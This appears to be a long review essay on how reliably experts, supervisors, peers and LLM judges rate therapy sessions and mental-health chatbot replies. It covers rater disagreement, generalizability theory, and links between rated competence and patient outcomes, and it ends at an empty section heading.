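Jafari and colleagues studied which kind of disagreement affects expert ratings of AI. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as heavy drinking, psychosis or thoughts of suicide, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. One user, for example, mentions an after-work routine that has become "more... elaborate" and looks from his wife, while another says outright that he drinks far more than he used to. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts, giving 360 replies.

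Three psychiatrists then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had produced it. They had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. The factors were severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries (how clearly the reply conveys the limits of an AI and when to seek professional help) and actionability (how practical and encouraging the suggested steps were).

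Agreement was poor on every factor. For a single psychiatrist, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised the ICC to only 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening, consistent with the Spearman–Brown formula. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 on boundaries would require 42 psychiatrists.

The psychiatrists disagreed more on topics where mistakes are most dangerous. Their ratings lay 0.60 points from their shared average on replies to suicidal users and 0.57 points on replies about self-harm. Disagreement was as high on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations as on those about suicide. The psychiatrists agreed most on replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the distance was 0.46 points. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only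 about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

Some of the low ICCs may exaggerate the disagreement. On the two harm factors, the psychiatrists' ratings were typically within half a point of their average, and one of the three gave mean scores of 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5. When most replies get similar scores, the ICC falls even if the raters agree fairly closely, because there is little real variation to detect.

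The experts disagreed, however, when they rated boundaries. One psychiatrist, whom Jafari and colleagues call Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Expert A rated the same replies 3, 4 or 5. Both had understood the rubric but expected different things of a chatbot. In an interview afterwards, Expert C explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it enough for a reply not to claim to be therapy and to suggest professional help.

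The interviews also revealed wider differences. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and so rated harmless but thin replies quite well. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and saw a safe reply as a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Expert C stressed culture and circumstances, which a model usually has no information about. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not remove it.

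That conclusion is convincing for boundaries, where Expert C's rule accounts for nearly all of Expert C's scores, but less so for the other factors. The psychiatrists explained their ratings after finishing them, and people can usually find principled reasons for what they have already done. The paper also interprets Expert C's high harm scores as a sign that Expert C thought the replies more dangerous, but on the printed rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If Expert C followed the rubric, Expert C was the least worried of the three about harm, which makes it less clear that Expert C's outlook was consistently severe. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, it is also hard to distinguish a philosophy from a personal habit.

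Re-rating would help distinguish random error from stable differences in standards. If the psychiatrists scored 50 of the replies again a month later, without seeing their earlier marks, random error would make each psychiatrist's two sets of scores differ. With stable differences in standards, each would score consistently but still disagree with the others. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist rate each reply only once, and acknowledge that they could not check this.

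### What to do when raters disagree about what is good

When Expert A gave a reply 4 for boundaries, Expert C nearly always gave it 2. The average is 3, which in the rubric means a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive. Neither psychiatrist thought the reply fit that description. A reply that gets 3 from everyone also has the same average as one that gets 5, 3 and 1, even though the raters agree that the first is mediocre and disagree about whether the second is excellent, mediocre or terrible.

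The simplest remedy is to report the spread of ratings alongside the average. This takes almost no extra work, and Jafari and colleagues suggest using wide disagreement as a signal that a case needs a cautious reply or human review. But human review is expensive, especially since the contentious cases include suicidal users, who can't wait days for a reviewer. Developers also can't tell from the spread which of two replies to prefer, and most training methods need such a preference.

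Developers can instead keep the scores separate. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical outlook before they start, so that each rating can be labeled with it. The developers of a crisis line could then give more weight to raters whose outlook suits that service. This takes many more raters, because each outlook needs a panel large enough to be reliable. It also works poorly for a general-purpose assistant, which may have to answer both someone curious about breathing exercises and someone in danger.

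The last possibility is to settle the standard by an explicit decision. Raters would hardly ever disagree about whether a reply says that it comes from an AI. A developer could leave that question to raters and decide separately whether every reply to a distressed user must say so. Somebody then has to take responsibility for the rule, which may be a bad one. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may reduce overreliance on AI but may also drive away people who have little other support.

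One objection to making experts discuss their differences until they agree is that they may merely conform. This is a good objection if the aim is to learn what experts think independently. It is weaker once a developer has openly adopted a rule and wants raters to apply it, because conformity is then the aim. But a high ICC would then show only that raters can follow the rule, not that the rule is good for users.

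The choice can differ by factor. For active listening, where one psychiatrist's ICC was nearly 0.30, more raters and better anchors might be enough. For boundaries, hiring 42 psychiatrists would be very expensive and would still leave the decision unmade.

### How many sessions and patients

Even perfect agreement about a session would not settle how good the therapist is. Generalizability theory, which Bloch and Norman (2012) introduce in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, extends the idea behind the ICC by splitting error into its different sources. Researchers first estimate how much of the variance comes from therapists, sessions and raters. They then calculate how reliable a score would be with other numbers of each. If different raters score each session, the coefficient is:

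G = T / (T + S/n + R/(n × m))

T is the variance between therapists, S is the variance between sessions by the same therapist, and R is the variance from raters plus any unexplained variance. There are n sessions, with m raters per session. The ICC was meant to detect differences between sessions, but these now count as error because the question is about the therapist. Adding raters reduces only the error from R, while adding sessions reduces the error from both S and R.

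This can have a large effect. Keen and Freeston (2008), in *Assessing competence in cognitive–behavioural therapy*, studied 52 trainees on a postgraduate course in Newcastle. Each trainee submitted two hour-long videotapes of sessions with real patients, and two examiners scored each tape on the CTS-R. Only about 14% of the variance came from lasting differences between trainees. Their results imply that about 44% came from differences between tapes and about 41% from examiners and unexplained error. The first and last rows of the table below come from applying the formula to these shares, and the middle rows are the paper's own results.

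| Tapes per trainee | Examiners per tape | Ratings per trainee | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 19 | 38 | 0.38 |
| 19 | 2 | 38 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.80 |

With only two tapes, even an unlimited number of examiners could not raise G above about 0.39. Spreading the same effort over more tapes works far better, and reaching 0.80 takes the least effort with 24 tapes and one examiner per tape. The course was already doing more than many employers would, yet for over nine in ten trainees the margin of error around their average mark included a fail. If anything, these figures overstate reliability, because when two examiners clashed, a third marked the tape and Keen and Freeston used the two closest scores.

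Other researchers applied the same theory to ratings of adherence and competence from the NIDA Collaborative Cocaine Treatment Study, an American trial of treatments for cocaine dependence. They found that a dependable score for how a therapist treats one patient requires about five to ten sessions, and a dependable score for the therapist overall requires four to 14 patients, depending on the type of treatment. Many studies rate fewer sessions or patients than this.

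Patients affect the ratings so much because they help produce the performance that raters score. Imel, Baer and Martino found that the adherence and competence of therapists treating addiction varied from one of their patients to another. Patients' motivation at the start of a session and the number of days they used drugs during treatment consistently predicted the ratings. A therapist whose next three patients arrive eager to change may look more skilful than a colleague whose patients were sent by a court.

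The main source of error varies between settings. In *Evaluating psychotherapist competence*, Kring, Cozart and colleagues (2022) asked 11 psychologists to rate eight trainees from 129 clips of about five minutes each. Most of the error came from the raters, some of whom were more lenient overall and some of whom favoured particular trainees. When raters are the main source of error, adding more of them is more worthwhile than it was in Newcastle. Anyone planning a large assessment should run a small study of this kind first, since results from another clinic or scale may not apply.

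### Standardised patients

Assessors can reduce variation between patients by having every therapist treat the same standardised patient, a person who has learned to play someone with a particular disorder. Fairburn and Cooper note that medical schools have long used standardised patients in practical examinations, while Kühne, Heinze and Weck (2020), in *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision*, describe their use in evaluating psychotherapy training as still limited. A standardised patient can present a trainee with a rare or risky situation that might not arise in a year of ordinary practice, and nobody is harmed if the trainee handles it badly.

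Role plays with standardised patients also avoid the need for patients' consent, which can distort a sample of real sessions. For *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024), Bergvall, Linde and colleagues told 130 patients in Stockholm about their study. Thirty-eight declined, 18 of them because they were uncomfortable with the recording, including four who cited social anxiety. The recorded sessions were therefore missing some patients whose fears might have made them particularly hard to treat. Bergvall and colleagues assessed the competence of the 29 therapists using role plays with a standardised patient, and 76% of the therapists reached the CTS-R pass mark of 36.

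Raters can agree very closely when the role play is short and its task narrow. In the child-treatment part of Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues' study, clinicians had eight minutes to prepare an anxious child, played by an undergraduate, to face something frightening. The ICC was 0.98 for adherence and 0.92 for skill. But the role play covered only a small part of what a child therapist does.

The actors who play simulated patients also differ. In *Where it all begins*, a study of psychology students, 17.5% of the variance in students' skill during simulated sessions lay between seminars, which had different simulated patients and supervisors. When the students instead responded to fixed situations, the figure was 0.1%. A simulated patient responds to what the therapist says, which makes the exercise more realistic but less standardized.

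The larger worry is that people behave differently with an actor. *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ* (Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023) compared how 36 Swedish cattle vets performed in role plays and on real farms when trying to persuade farmers to take better preventive care of their herds. With real farmers, the vets scored lower on empathy, partnership and drawing out the farmers' own reasons for change. The actors may not account for the whole gap, because the role plays took place by telephone and most vets had several consultations of a different kind on the farms. The vets' rank order was similar in the two settings, so the role plays were still some use for telling better communicators from worse ones.

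Earlier comparisons with therapists gave less reason to think that role plays rank them in the same order as real sessions do. Bard and colleagues cite one in which scores from the two correlated at 0.05 to 0.27, and another in which the average correlation was 0.4. A role play can show that a therapist is able to do something when an examiner is listening. Recordings of real sessions are needed to show whether the therapist does it when tired and facing a silent patient. A pass mark set on one kind of evidence shouldn't be applied to the other.

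### How many prompts and users an AI evaluation needs

The same reasoning applies to a model, with users in place of patients, conversations in place of sessions and judges in place of examiners. Suppose a developer tests a counselling chatbot on 50 prompts and runs the judge ten times on each reply to make the scores more stable. This is like having 19 examiners rate two tapes. The judge's random errors shrink, but the developer learns nothing more about how the chatbot replies to other users. Spending the same money on 500 prompts, each judged once, would usually be better.

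Counting prompts can also give false comfort. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 replies by having 50 simulated users send 20 messages each. Replies to the same user tend to be similar in quality, since a user who is easy to help is likely to stay so. If the correlation between them is ρ and each user sends m messages, N replies are worth roughly this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

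If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 replies give about as much information as 150 independent ones. Adding users would help much more than lengthening the conversations, just as the researchers in the cocaine study needed more patients per therapist, not only more sessions per patient.

The number of prompts needed varies between evaluations, but a developer can calculate it the way Keen and Freeston did. A pilot might use 30 users with three conversations each, and have two judges score every conversation. From the variances in these scores, the developer could calculate how many users, conversations per user and judges the full evaluation needs. The developer may have to repeat the pilot for a new model, because Jafari and colleagues found that disagreement among their psychiatrists depended on whose replies they were reading, and was greatest on boundaries when the replies came from GPT-5.

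Developers have some advantages over clinical examiners. They can generate thousands of conversations cheaply, and they can send the same prompts to two models so that neither is disadvantaged by getting harder ones. They can also use another language model to simulate the user, which provides a standardised patient without the fatigue of a human actor. But developers still have to find out whether a chatbot that does well with simulated users also does well with real ones. That requires a sample of real conversations, which raises the same privacy and consent problems that clinics face.

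A dependable average may also be the wrong goal. Suppose one user in 1,000 gets a reply that could seriously hurt them. An evaluation with 300 independent prompts has about a 74% chance of containing no such reply, and lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. Even then, the judge has to recognise the dangerous reply, and the three psychiatrists had some of their lowest agreement on replies to suicidal users.

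## Choosing who rates: the performer, the supervisor or an outsider

Therapy researchers usually get their ratings from outsiders, who listen to a recording and have no part in the treatment. The outside coders in *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* (Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2022) had each trained for 120 hours and practised together every week. Most clinics can't afford this, so they rely on therapists' accounts of their own work or on the opinion of a supervisor who knows them. These cheaper ratings are worth having if they match what an outsider would report, or if they contain something true that an outsider would miss.

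### Therapists rating themselves

*Correspondence of motivational enhancement treatment integrity ratings among therapists, supervisors, and observers* (Martino, Ball and colleagues, 2009) compared all three kinds of rater in a trial of an addiction treatment that uses motivational interviewing. The three groups agreed reasonably well on whether a therapist had used several of the basic methods, but therapists and supervisors rated adherence and competence more favourably than the observers did.

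In *A Randomized Trial to Identify Accurate Measurement Methods for Adherence*, Becker-Haimes, Marcus and colleagues looked for a cheap substitute for recordings. They randomly assigned 126 clinicians who treated young people to fill in a form about their sessions, discuss them in an interview with the patient's chart at hand, or demonstrate their methods in a role play. Compared with recordings of the sessions, clinicians overstated their adherence on the form and in the interview, while the role play gave scores close to those from the recordings. Clinicians seem to exaggerate less when they have to show a method than when they only report it. The form had safeguards against careless ratings. According to *Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?*, clinicians complete it within 48 hours of a session, after half an hour of training and with a manual of sample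 ratings.

Beckman and colleagues' results make it unlikely that therapists all inflate their self-ratings by the same amount. If they did, the ratings would still show who the best therapists were. The study followed 134 employees of a Swedish agency that cares for troubled young people and adults with addictions. Half had the agency's usual group supervision. The others had six monthly telephone sessions in which a supervisor went through the coders' scores for their latest recording. Everyone recorded 20 minutes of motivational interviewing at the start, after six months and after twelve, and then rated their own performance on nine measures that mirrored the coders' scale. The correlations between self-ratings and coders' scores included the following.

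| Measure | Telephone, start | Telephone, 12 months | Group, start | Group, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Collaboration | −0.30 | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Reflections compared with questions | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Complex compared with simple reflections | 0.13 | −0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average of all nine measures | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

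At the start, counsellors' ratings of their own empathy did not predict the coders' ratings of it. Errors by the coders can't explain this. Their reliability for empathy was 0.69, so a perfect self-rating could have correlated with their scores at up to √0.69, or about 0.83.

Beckman and colleagues expected the telephone group to become better at judging themselves. Self-ratings moved closer to the coders' scores on some measures, but the telephone group gained no advantage. The higher correlations in the group that had ordinary supervision may be due to chance, since 40% of the participants dropped out and only 62 provided data at twelve months. The telephone group probably gained no advantage because nobody showed the counsellors their self-ratings again. A counsellor who gives herself a 4 for empathy and later hears that the coder gave her a 2 may have forgotten the 4, so she needs to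 see both scores together to learn that she overrates herself.

For unknown reasons, self-reports are more accurate in some settings than in others. *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment* describes a study by Hogue and colleagues in which therapists' ratings of their own family therapy matched those of trained observers, but their ratings of their own motivational interviewing and CBT did not.

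Calloway, Creed and colleagues (2025) found in *A comparison of scalable routine clinical materials and observer ratings* that clinicians' checklists of the CBT methods they had used correlated with observers' ratings of adherence. But only the checklists were associated with later changes in patients' depression. This is one study, and the association could be a fluke. Still, it is a reason not to treat agreement with an outsider as the only test of a rating, since the outsider may be missing something.

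### Supervisors, leniency and halo

Supervisors have less reason than therapists to overrate the therapists' work, and more experience to judge it with. *Concordance between clinician, supervisor and observer ratings of therapeutic competence in CBT* (Caron, Muggeo and colleagues, 2019) compares ratings of 59 clinicians who gave anxious pupils either CBT or the school's usual help in a trial in American schools. The clinicians rated their own confidence after each therapy session (1,898 ratings), supervisors rated competence after each supervision session (613), and independent observers rated recordings (395). Both the clinicians' and the supervisors' ratings correlated only weakly with the observers'. Some of the disagreement was inevitable, because the clinicians rated confidence rather than competence and the supervisors rated after supervision sessions rather than therapy sessions. In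 the group that gave the usual help, agreement among supervisors and clinicians was higher when the clinicians were more competent and when supervisors had observed sessions. Neither factor made such a difference in the CBT group.

Gonsalvez and Crowe (2014), in *Evaluation of Psychology Practitioner Competence in Clinical Supervision*, attribute much of the trouble with supervisors' ratings to two biases: leniency, which means marking too high, and the halo effect that worried Young and Beck. Suppose a trainee deserves 2 for agenda, 5 for warmth, 3 for questioning and 4 for homework. A lenient supervisor might give 3, 6, 4 and 5. Such marking would pass some trainees who should fail, but it would still show them what to work on. A supervisor under a halo effect might give 4 for everything. The average would be close to right, but the scores wouldn't show the trainee which skills to work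 on.

Supervisors' ratings of the same trainee in quite different areas correlate very highly, which suggests a halo effect. In one analysis of 291 placement reports, a single factor for general clinical skill accounted for much of the variation across 11 areas of competence. Ratings from one placement also predict ratings on the next poorly, which is odd if the high correlations arise because some trainees have a broad and lasting ability. Most supervisors admit that their own ratings are biased and believe that their colleagues' are too. Gonsalvez and Crowe suggest that a supervisor who has spent months building up an anxious trainee's confidence finds it hard to then judge that trainee.

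However, supervisors know things that an outsider cannot. They see a trainee with many patients over several months, and they notice whether criticism leads to any change. They also know how the trainee treats colleagues, and whether she told anyone when a patient mentioned suicide. An outsider with one recording has none of this information, and Keen and Freeston's results from Newcastle showed how little one or two tapes reveal about a therapist. So when Borders and Fong found a correlation of only 0.12 between supervisors' overall ratings and those of experts who had heard a single tape, the supervisors may have been closer to the truth.

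That defence fails when both sides judge the same piece of work. Gonsalvez and Crowe cite a study by Dienst and Armstrong in which they did this, and the ratings still correlated at only 0.24. Unreliable marking would explain part of the shortfall. If each side's ratings had a reliability of 0.5, they would correlate at only about 0.5 even if the raters had identical views of good work. But 0.24 is about half of that, and a supervisor's wider knowledge of the trainee could explain the rest only if it influenced the marks for a session it had no bearing on, which would be a halo effect.

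The supervisor's knowledge is valuable, but an overall mark is a bad way to collect it. Course staff would learn more by asking the supervisor specific questions, such as whether the trainee kept proper notes, sought help when a patient was at risk, and changed anything after being corrected. An outsider could score the recordings.

Supervisors may also see progress that others do not. Caron, Ginsburg and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician and Consultation Factors Associated with CBT Fidelity Growth*, followed 33 school clinicians who received regular advice from consultants after their CBT training. Independent observers saw no change in adherence or competence, while the consultants' ratings of competence tended to rise. Those ratings rose less for clinicians who had more consultation and for those whose recordings the consultants reviewed more often, which counts against the idea that consultants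 saw improvement because they had worked for it. Listening to the recordings may have kept the ratings lower, or struggling clinicians may have received more help.

### Peers in Goa

Where experts are scarce, colleagues can rate each other. *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* (Singla, Weobong and colleagues, 2014) reports on peer rating among 19 lay therapists in Goa, India, who had no previous training in mental health. The therapists treated depression or harmful drinking, and each week a small group listened to a recording of a whole session. The therapist had already scored the session alone, and peers and an expert then scored it independently from 0 to 4 before discussing it. Experts led the groups in the first stage, then peers took turns. The study covered 189 sessions over about ten months.

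| Skills rated | Peers above experts, first stage | Peers above experts, last stage | Self above experts, first stage | Self above experts, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for drinking | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Treatment for depression | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| General counselling | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The peers' leniency roughly halved, although on the depression scale it first grew to 0.30 in the middle stage. By the end, no difference between peers and experts was statistically significant. Singla and colleagues conclude that lay therapists can learn to assess each other's sessions as well as experts do.

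The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Singla and colleagues planned for about 30 sessions per stage to detect a gap of 0.3 points, so they would probably have missed a gap of 0.1. More importantly, two groups can have the same average and still disagree about every session. In the last stage, the experts' scores for general counselling ranged from 1.60 to 4.00, while the peers' ranged only from 2.08 to 3.40. Averaging several peers' marks would narrow the range somewhat, but peers may also have avoided giving harsh marks to people they worked with every week. All the raters knew whose session they were hearing. Only 12 of the 19 therapists went on to the second stage, after passing a competence test, so the weakest sessions, where colleagues are most tempted to be kind, were probably rarer from then on.

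Still, the peers could compare their own marks with other people's for the same session every week, which most of the Swedish counsellors could not do. They also preferred being supervised by each other. Some had found the experts too critical, and thought that leading a group built their confidence and made everyone take part. These are strong reasons to use peers in a service whose realistic alternative is no supervision, regardless of how accurate their marks are.

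### Models that grade themselves

A language model can grade its own replies at almost no cost to the developer. The evidence on therapists applies only partly here, because a therapist rates a session from memory and would like it to have gone well. A model acting as judge receives the whole text, like a therapist listening to a tape of her own session, and the developer doesn't have to tell it who wrote the reply.

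But the judge can share the writer's errors. If a model learned from its training data that two medicines are safe together when they aren't, it may recommend the combination and then, as judge, mark the recommendation correct. A judge can also show self-preference, scoring a text higher because it resembles what the judge would have written.

One judge's scores aren't enough to detect self-preference, because the judge's own replies may really be better. A developer can test for it by having two models answer the same prompts and each judge both sets of replies. Suppose model A gives its own replies an average of 7.8 and B's replies 7.0, while model B gives A's replies 7.1 and its own 7.3. A's replies lead by 0.8 points when A judges and trail by 0.2 when B judges, so changing the judge shifts the gap by a full point. To find out which judge is biased, the developer needs people to rate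 a sample of the replies. If trained raters put A's replies ahead by 0.7, model B is probably the biased one.

Developers often use a judge model that another company trained. This should reduce self-preference, but it does less to reduce shared errors, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Two judges from different companies may therefore rate a reply as good for the same wrong reason.

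### Machine scoring of therapy sessions

A recent study of machine scoring took the precaution of using a different model to rate the performance. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* (2026) describes a system in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini played a trainee therapist and another played the patient, for ten exchanges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then scored the transcript. For CBT it used the 11 items of the CTRS, and for motivational interviewing it used nine items, each scored from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote prompts for a novice, an intermediate and an expert trainee, and ran each with 102 imaginary patients for CBT and 133 for motivational interviewing.

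The judge's average CBT scores were 0.83 for the novice, 2.18 for the intermediate trainee and 4.38 for the expert. Sixteen people also scored ten transcripts of each treatment. The ICC for a single person was 0.77 for CBT and 0.87 for motivational interviewing. The ICC between the judge and the average of the 16 people was 0.93 for CBT and 0.96 for motivational interviewing.

The judge did about as well as a good member of the panel. When the researchers compared each person with the average of the other 15, the typical ICC was 0.88 for CBT and 0.94 for motivational interviewing. The judge's agreement with the panel's average doesn't show that it is better than people, because any sensible rater will agree better with an average of 16 ratings than with another individual.

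The panel was a modest standard. Three members were physicians with experience of both treatments, and the other 13 came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. The researchers required English as a first language, and none of the 16 had calibrated their scoring on practice sessions as professional coders do. Yet a single member was more reliable on CBT than the raters in the original study of the CTRS, whose ICC was 0.59. This is most likely because the transcripts were easy to score. The researchers instructed the novice to give premature advice and neglect the agenda, and the expert to set an agenda and use Socratic questions, both of which the scoring form rewarded. High agreement shows that both the judge and the panel could tell which instructions the trainee had followed. Real trainees don't have instructions that match the form, and those near the pass mark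 do most things passably and a few things badly.

Even on these transcripts, the judge's mark for a CBT item differed from the panel's average by 0.62 points on a scale of 0 to 6. Errors in both directions would partly cancel in the total. If all the errors were in the same direction, they would shift the total by nearly seven points out of 66, enough to change many pass-or-fail decisions at a pass mark of 40.

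The researchers also tested the judge on 133 public transcripts of motivational interviewing, whose labels of high or low quality came from the original videos. It classified 91.7% of them correctly. But 110 of the 133 were labeled high quality, so a judge that rated every session high would have scored 82.7%. The reported figures imply that the judge rated five of the 23 low-quality sessions as high quality. The transcripts were already public, so the judge may also have been trained on them.

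The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and recommend testing the system with trained coders and human trainees. They used small models, but replacing the judge with one of the much stronger models now available would not make the test more informative, because the weakness is in the transcripts. A better test would use recordings of real trainees, including many near the pass mark, and would compare the judge with trained coders separately for good and bad sessions. The recordings would need sound, because a transcript can't show whether a therapist who says "take your time" then waits patiently.

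### Developers and outside assessors

A company that tests its own model is much like a clinical supervisor. Its staff have the training data, unreleased versions and months of records of the model at work. They have also spent those months trying to improve it, and the company earns money if it passes. An outsider who can only use the public version is like a rater who has heard only one tape.

An AI company could let outside assessors test unreleased models and read internal records. The assessors would then know far more than a rater who has only one tape of a therapy session, but the company would still set the terms of their work.

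Limiting what assessors may examine can have the same effect as letting a trainee choose which tape to submit. The assessors may report honestly on everything they are allowed to examine and never look where the model does worst. A right to delay the report matters most just before a model is released, because people may be using the model by the time the report appears. Assessors who work beside a company's staff for months may become lenient for the same reasons that supervisors do. The company could check for this by sending a sample of the same records to a second team that has never met the developers.

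### Which source to use

For feedback, the best rater is whoever can tell the performer most precisely what to change. This is usually a supervisor or a peer who has listened to the recording. A little leniency does no great harm here. Therapists should rate themselves too, as long as they then compare their marks with someone else's. Gonsalvez and Crowe support self-ratings and peer ratings for feedback, but not for deciding who qualifies. Similarly, a model can usefully criticise its own draft, because a developer can discard a bad suggestion.

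For certification, nobody who trained the candidate or gains from a pass should set the mark. Gonsalvez and Freestone point out that psychologists would distrust a doctoral thesis examined only by the student's own supervisor, yet let a placement supervisor alone certify clinical competence. Independent raters should score several recordings that the examiners, not the candidate, have chosen. The supervisor should report on conduct. A serious concern could then block a pass, but praise should not raise a failing mark. Similarly, an AI developer's own tests can be grounds for stopping a release but are not enough to justify one.

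For research, the raters should be outsiders who don't know which treatment or model they are rating, whether the work came from before or after training, or how the patient fared. A cheaper source of ratings, such as a therapist's checklist or a machine judge, can replace most of these raters once researchers have checked it against trained raters on a sample from the same setting. If it will be used on real sessions, checking it on synthetic transcripts is not enough.

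## Testing ratings against patient outcomes

Outside raters can agree closely on what a good session looks like and still be wrong about what helps patients. The direct test is whether patients do better when their therapists score higher. Two large reviews, one of adults and one of young people, together cover 97 studies that ran this test.

### How researchers run the test

In a trial in Frankfurt and Freiburg, ten therapists gave patients with social anxiety up to 16 weekly sessions of cognitive therapy. For *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012) had videotapes for 34 of the 38 patients and picked two sessions for each, one from the middle of treatment and one from near its beginning or end. Two trained raters scored each session on the version of the CTRS that David Clark and colleagues had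 written for social anxiety. The average of the four ratings was the competence score for that patient's therapy. After treatment, other assessors rated each patient's improvement from 1 (very much improved) to 7 (very much worse). The raters did not know how the patients had fared, and the assessors did not know who had received treatment.

Ginzburg and colleagues used a second outcome, a scale of fear and avoidance, and adjusted it for how anxious each patient had been at the start. Studies that skip this adjustment are hard to interpret. Dagnan, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*, mention an anger-management study in which ratings of the therapists correlated at 0.43 with how participants later responded to provocation. The analysis did not adjust for how angry the participants had been beforehand. If calm people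 are easier to treat, their therapists may have been rated highly without making any difference.

In the social anxiety trial, ratings of competence, adherence and how difficult the patient was together accounted for 48% of the variance in improvement and 20% of the variance on the fear and avoidance scale. Only competence contributed significantly. The choice of strategies for changing socially anxious thinking was among the items that best predicted improvement, which supports Fairburn and Cooper's complaint that general scales leave out the procedures that matter. But pacing and interpersonal effectiveness, which are also on the general scale, predicted improvement too.

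This is one of the strongest results in the field, but there are several reasons to treat the 48% with caution. With only ten therapists, one or two outstanding ones could produce much of the link. For some patients, the second tape came from the last three sessions, when a rater might already see that the patient was better. The study also did not randomly assign patients to skilful or clumsy therapy, so something about the patients may have raised both the ratings and the outcomes. Ginzburg and colleagues checked one such factor, the patient's difficulty, and found that it did not predict improvement, but the raters had judged nearly all the patients easy.

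### What a correlation of a given size means

Most studies report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variance in outcomes that the ratings account for. The table shows some correlations in other terms.

| Correlation | Share of variance | Chance that the patient with the higher-rated therapy did better | Difference in final PHQ-9 score |
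|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 51% | 0.1 points |
| 0.07 | 0.5% | 52% | 0.4 points |
| 0.17 | 3% | 55% | 1.0 point |
| 0.24 | 6% | 58% | 1.4 points |
| 0.38 | 14% | 62% | 2.3 points |
| 0.69 | 48% | 74% | 4.1 points |

The third column compares two patients picked at random, assuming that ratings and outcomes both follow a bell curve. The last column compares average therapy with therapy rated one standard deviation higher, which means it is rated above about 84% of the rest. This column assumes that final PHQ-9 scores, adjusted for starting scores, have a standard deviation of six points.

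A correlation of 0.17 is useful for some purposes but not others. An average gain of one point would be valuable to a health service with 100,000 patients a year, if raising therapists' ratings really caused it. But someone who used the ratings to guess which of two patients had done better would be right only slightly more often than by tossing a coin.

A correlation also misses curved relationships. Power and colleagues cite a finding by Barber and colleagues, from the cocaine study, that drug counselling may work best with a medium level of adherence. If too little and too much adherence were equally bad, the correlation would be close to zero even though adherence mattered a lot.

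Small correlations are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.17, a study needs about 270 patients, and for 0.07 it needs about 1,600. The samples in Power and colleagues' review averaged 90 patients, and at that size only correlations above about 0.21 are statistically significant. So a typical study will probably miss a small link, and any significant correlation it finds will probably be too large. The meta-analyses are therefore a better guide than any single study, because they average the results of many studies and give larger ones more weight.

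### The first three meta-analyses

Webb, Derubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, reviewed 36 studies, with 32 results for adherence and 17 for competence. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. One explanation they offer is that adherence and competence play little role in whether symptoms change. They also warn against relying on the averages, because the results varied more than chance would produce. The correlation between competence and outcome was larger in studies of depression, and in studies that did not adjust for the working relationship between patient and therapist (the alliance).

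*The Relationship between Therapist's Competence and Adherence to Outcome in Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy* (Zarafonitis-Mueller, Kuhr and Bechdolf, 2014) reviewed only CBT and found more encouraging results. Across seven studies, competence correlated with outcome at 0.24, and at 0.38 for patients with depression. Seven studies of adherence showed no significant link with outcome. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, since Webb and colleagues also found a stronger link for depression. But the 0.38 comes from only some of the seven studies, and averages based on so few tend to change as more studies are added.

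Research on children and adolescents produced the opposite pattern. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered 35 studies. Adherence had a small but significant correlation with outcome (0.096). The correlations for competence (0.026, from only nine results) and for scores that combined the two (0.06) were not significant.

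Counting the studies that found a link between adherence and outcomes gives a misleading picture of its strength. In Collyer and colleagues' review, 24 of the 29 studies of adherence reported a significant link with at least one outcome. But a study that tests several outcomes has several chances to find a link, and the average link accounts for slightly less than 1% of the variance. Even that may be an overestimate, because the review left out unpublished dissertations, which Webb and colleagues had included. When Collyer and colleagues estimated the effect of missing unfavourable results, the correlation fell to 0.07 if the problem was moderate and to −0.19 if it was severe. Their statistical test found no sign that results were missing, though with so few studies it could have failed to detect the problem.

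The treatments studied, more than the patients' ages, may explain why adherence seemed to matter for young people and competence for adults. Nearly half of the studies in the youth review were of family therapy, mostly for teenagers who were breaking the law or using drugs, and only seven were of CBT.

### Power and colleagues' 62 studies

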